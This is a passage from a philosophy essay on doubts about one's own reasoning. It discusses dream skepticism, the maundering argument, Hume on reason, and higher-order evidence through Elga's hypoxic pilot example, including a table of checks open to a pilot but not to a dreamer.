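The dream skeptic might be able to give up Iterativity. Tymoczko and Vogel describe an argument that doesn't need it. In their example, the British politician John Major believes the composer Berlioz was French. If Berlioz was French, Major isn't *falsely* dreaming that he was. So if Major has a warrant for his belief, he also has one for thinking he isn't falsely dreaming it. The skeptic denies that Major has the second warrant, and concludes that he doesn't have the first.

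This version doesn't seem to extend to arithmetic. Nobody can falsely dream that two and three make five, because that can't be false. Tymoczko and Vogel also attribute to Wright the principle that people always have a warrant for logical truths. By that principle, Major has a warrant for thinking that he isn't falsely dreaming that two and three make five. He might still believe the sum for a bad reason, which is a separate worry.

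### Is everyone always maundering?

O'Hara mainly objects to the second premise of the maundering argument. Wright assumes that anyone can work out that maundering excludes competent reasoning. But people who are maundering can't work out anything. We should therefore claim only that *if* a person isn't maundering, she has a warrant for the second premise.

Wright showed that if nobody has a warrant for thinking that they aren't maundering, then nobody has a warrant for the second premise either. But anyone who isn't maundering does have a warrant for that premise. It follows that everyone is always maundering, and nobody has ever reasoned competently.

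The argument must go wrong somewhere, because it starts with the claim that people can't justify their belief that their reasoning works and ends with the claim that their reasoning never works. Their reasoning could work even if they can't justify believing that it does.

The mistake may plausibly be Iterativity, the rule that anyone who gets a warrant by reasoning also has a warrant for thinking that they did, and hence for thinking that they aren't maundering. If we give up the rule, someone can reason well without any warrant for thinking that they do. This blocks O'Hara's conclusion, but also Wright's answer to the dream skeptic, which uses the same rule.

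O'Hara reports a reply that Wright suggested to him. Nobody can ever have a warrant for believing both premises of O'Hara's argument at once, because a person who is maundering has no warrant for anything, and for a person who isn't, believing both premises leads to a contradiction. On this reply, the argument should never persuade anyone.

O'Hara agrees, but points out that a skeptic would say the same thing. If everyone is always maundering, nobody has a warrant for believing it. Wright's reply shows that the skeptical position defeats itself, but not that it is false.

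A claim can be true of someone who could not rationally believe it. Nobody can rationally believe "I am unconscious", because a person has to be conscious to believe anything, but at any moment it is true of many people. Similarly, a person whose reasoning had failed completely could not rationally conclude that it had failed, but their reasoning would still have failed.

Showing that a doubt is unstable still has some value. If I can't rationally believe that all my reasoning is worthless, I can't use this belief to decide what to do. Nobody can give me a good argument for it either, since I would have to trust my reasoning to follow the argument. But I can't conclude that my reasoning is good just because I can't coherently believe it is worthless.

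### Hume on reason

A person who finds both the skeptical argument and the objection to it convincing might go back and forth between them. Rinard thinks that someone who has been through this once can stop. The premises may still look plausible, but the person can decline to accept them because they remember that doing so led to incoherence.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume observes that the rules of arithmetic are certain but that people make mistakes in applying them. A mathematician therefore grows more confident in a new proof each time she checks it, and more confident still when her friends approve it. But her estimate of how often she makes mistakes may itself be mistaken, and so may her estimate of how reliable that first estimate is. Hume thought that each of these doubts should lower her confidence further, until none was left.

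The arithmetic doesn't require this. Suppose she starts with 95% confidence. If every correction multiplied it by 0.95, it would fall below 50% after 13 corrections and approach zero. But if each doubt is only a twentieth as large as the one before it, she multiplies by 0.9975, then by 0.999875, and so on, and her confidence never falls below 94.7%.

Doubt about one's own reliability need not lower one's confidence. Suppose a mathematician is 95% confident in a proof but isn't sure whether she gets 91% or 99% of proofs right. If she thinks both equally likely, she should still be 95% confident. Hume is right that she should allow for her mistakes, but wrong that she must end up with no confidence in anything.

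He didn't expect anyone to end up that way. He thought nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe, and that the later corrections are too strained to affect us much.

Hume also considered the charge that the skeptic's argument defeats itself. His opponents reasoned that if the argument is strong, reason has some authority, and if the argument is weak, it can't overthrow reason. Hume replied that reason starts out with full authority, and the skeptic relies on this authority to argue against reason. As the skeptic succeeds, reason and the argument against it grow weaker together, until both "vanish away into nothing". Tymoczko and Vogel's skeptic uses a similar strategy, arguing from premises that other people accept.

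Even if the two weaken each other, they need not both vanish, because a doubt can lose some of its support and settle at a lower level. In the crude model of Schwitzgebel's doubt, evidence that would have justified complete certainty of dreaming justifies only 50% confidence once it has undercut itself.

### The pilot

In recent decades, philosophers have studied more limited doubts about reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines higher-order evidence as evidence that bears on a believer's rational capacities, how well they have used them, or their evidential situation.

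In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) contrasts two reasons to become less confident that it will be sunny tomorrow. If an updated weather forecast is worse, I should lower my confidence, but my earlier confidence may have been perfectly rational. If I instead learn that someone drugged me before I read the forecast, I have a reason to suspect that I misjudged the evidence I already had.

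Adam Elga's example of a pilot, from *Lucky to Be Rational*, has become standard. The pilot has done some difficult calculations and is confident that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, the shortage of oxygen that made Williams's pilots overconfident. Pilots with hypoxia have crashed after happily making terrible decisions. Elga thinks the pilot should become much less confident that she did the calculations correctly.

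How much less confident she should be depends on her risk of hypoxia. Suppose that risk is 30%, and that her answers to such questions are right 99% of the time when she has enough oxygen and 60% of the time when she doesn't. Her answer then has a 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 87%, chance of being right, which is far too low for a flight over the ocean.

Her doubt doesn't undermine itself, even though she reached it by reasoning. The fuel calculation is difficult, but to doubt it she only has to read the altimeter and remember that high altitude is dangerous, which a mildly hypoxic person can probably still do. She also learned that rule on the ground, with plenty of oxygen. She doesn't have to work out the 87% if she remembers not to trust difficult calculations at this height.

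She can't use the fuel calculation to dismiss the doubt by reasoning that there is enough fuel, that this is the answer she got, and that her brain must therefore be working. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* discusses a similar case, in which someone draws a conclusion from statistical evidence and then learns that they may be bad at statistical thinking. They could hardly reassure themselves by going through the same statistics again.

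The pilot's original calculation may have been flawless. *Dispossessing Defeat* holds that self-doubt is arguably rational even then, because a person can have misleading evidence that their reasoning is faulty. Christensen thinks that in such cases the most rational response can violate some ideal of rationality. For example, the pilot's fuel and distance figures may guarantee that she will reach Hawaii, and ideally she would be confident of whatever her evidence guarantees. But she also ought to take the risk of hypoxia seriously, and she can't do that while remaining confident that she will arrive.

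Not everyone agrees that people should lower their confidence in a judgment when they learn that their judgment may be unreliable, and it is hard to find a general rule for such conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of an eyewitness who saw someone close up and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. It seems that the witness should have some doubt, but it isn't obvious what would justify setting aside what they saw.

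In an interview with 3:16 AM about disagreement, Christensen says that when equally well-placed people disagree, the main reason for changing one's mind is doubt about one's reliability, not one's rationality. The same distinction helps with dreams. A mathematician who may be dreaming doesn't have to decide that she is irrational, which might make it hard for her to go on thinking. She only has to accept that people often get proofs wrong when they are dreaming.

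### What the pilot can check and the dreamer can't

The pilot's doubt is useful largely because she can do something about it. A dreamer who suspects that her reasoning is impaired has much worse options:

| Check | Pilot | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Read an instrument | The altimeter works whatever the state of her brain | She may dream the reading |
| Ask someone else | A controller on the ground has plenty of oxygen | The other person may be part of the dream |
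| Fix the problem and try again | She can put on an oxygen mask or descend | She can try to wake up, but may only dream that she has |
| Use earlier work | She can consult a fuel plan from before takeoff | She may dream of having made one |

Suppose the pilot radios a controller who gets such questions right 99% of the time, and the controller agrees that there is enough fuel. If the pilot's and controller's mistakes are independent, her confidence should rise from 87% to about 99.9%. But a dreamed controller who agrees whenever the dreamer feels satisfied provides no evidence.

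The contrast isn't absolute. A pilot with severe hypoxia might misread the altimeter or imagine a voice on the radio, and would be no better off than a dreamer. Some dreamers are also in contact with the outside world. The sleepers who answered sums for Konkoly and colleagues heard real questions, and the researchers could have told them whether their answers were right. But the sleepers would have needed to recognize the voice as real, and one of them attributed his sums to a beeping lamp.

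A mathematician at her desk can check for ordinary mistakes in the same ways the pilot can. She can rest and reread the proof, or give it to a colleague. If she is awake, these are good checks, and she can become very confident that the proof is valid, with only her small doubt about dreaming left.

The two doubts also call for different responses. A pilot who ignores the risk of hypoxia may run out of fuel over the ocean. If the mathematician is only dreaming that she has a proof, she loses little by trusting it until she wakes up, because anything she does with it, such as submitting it to a journal, is also part of the dream.
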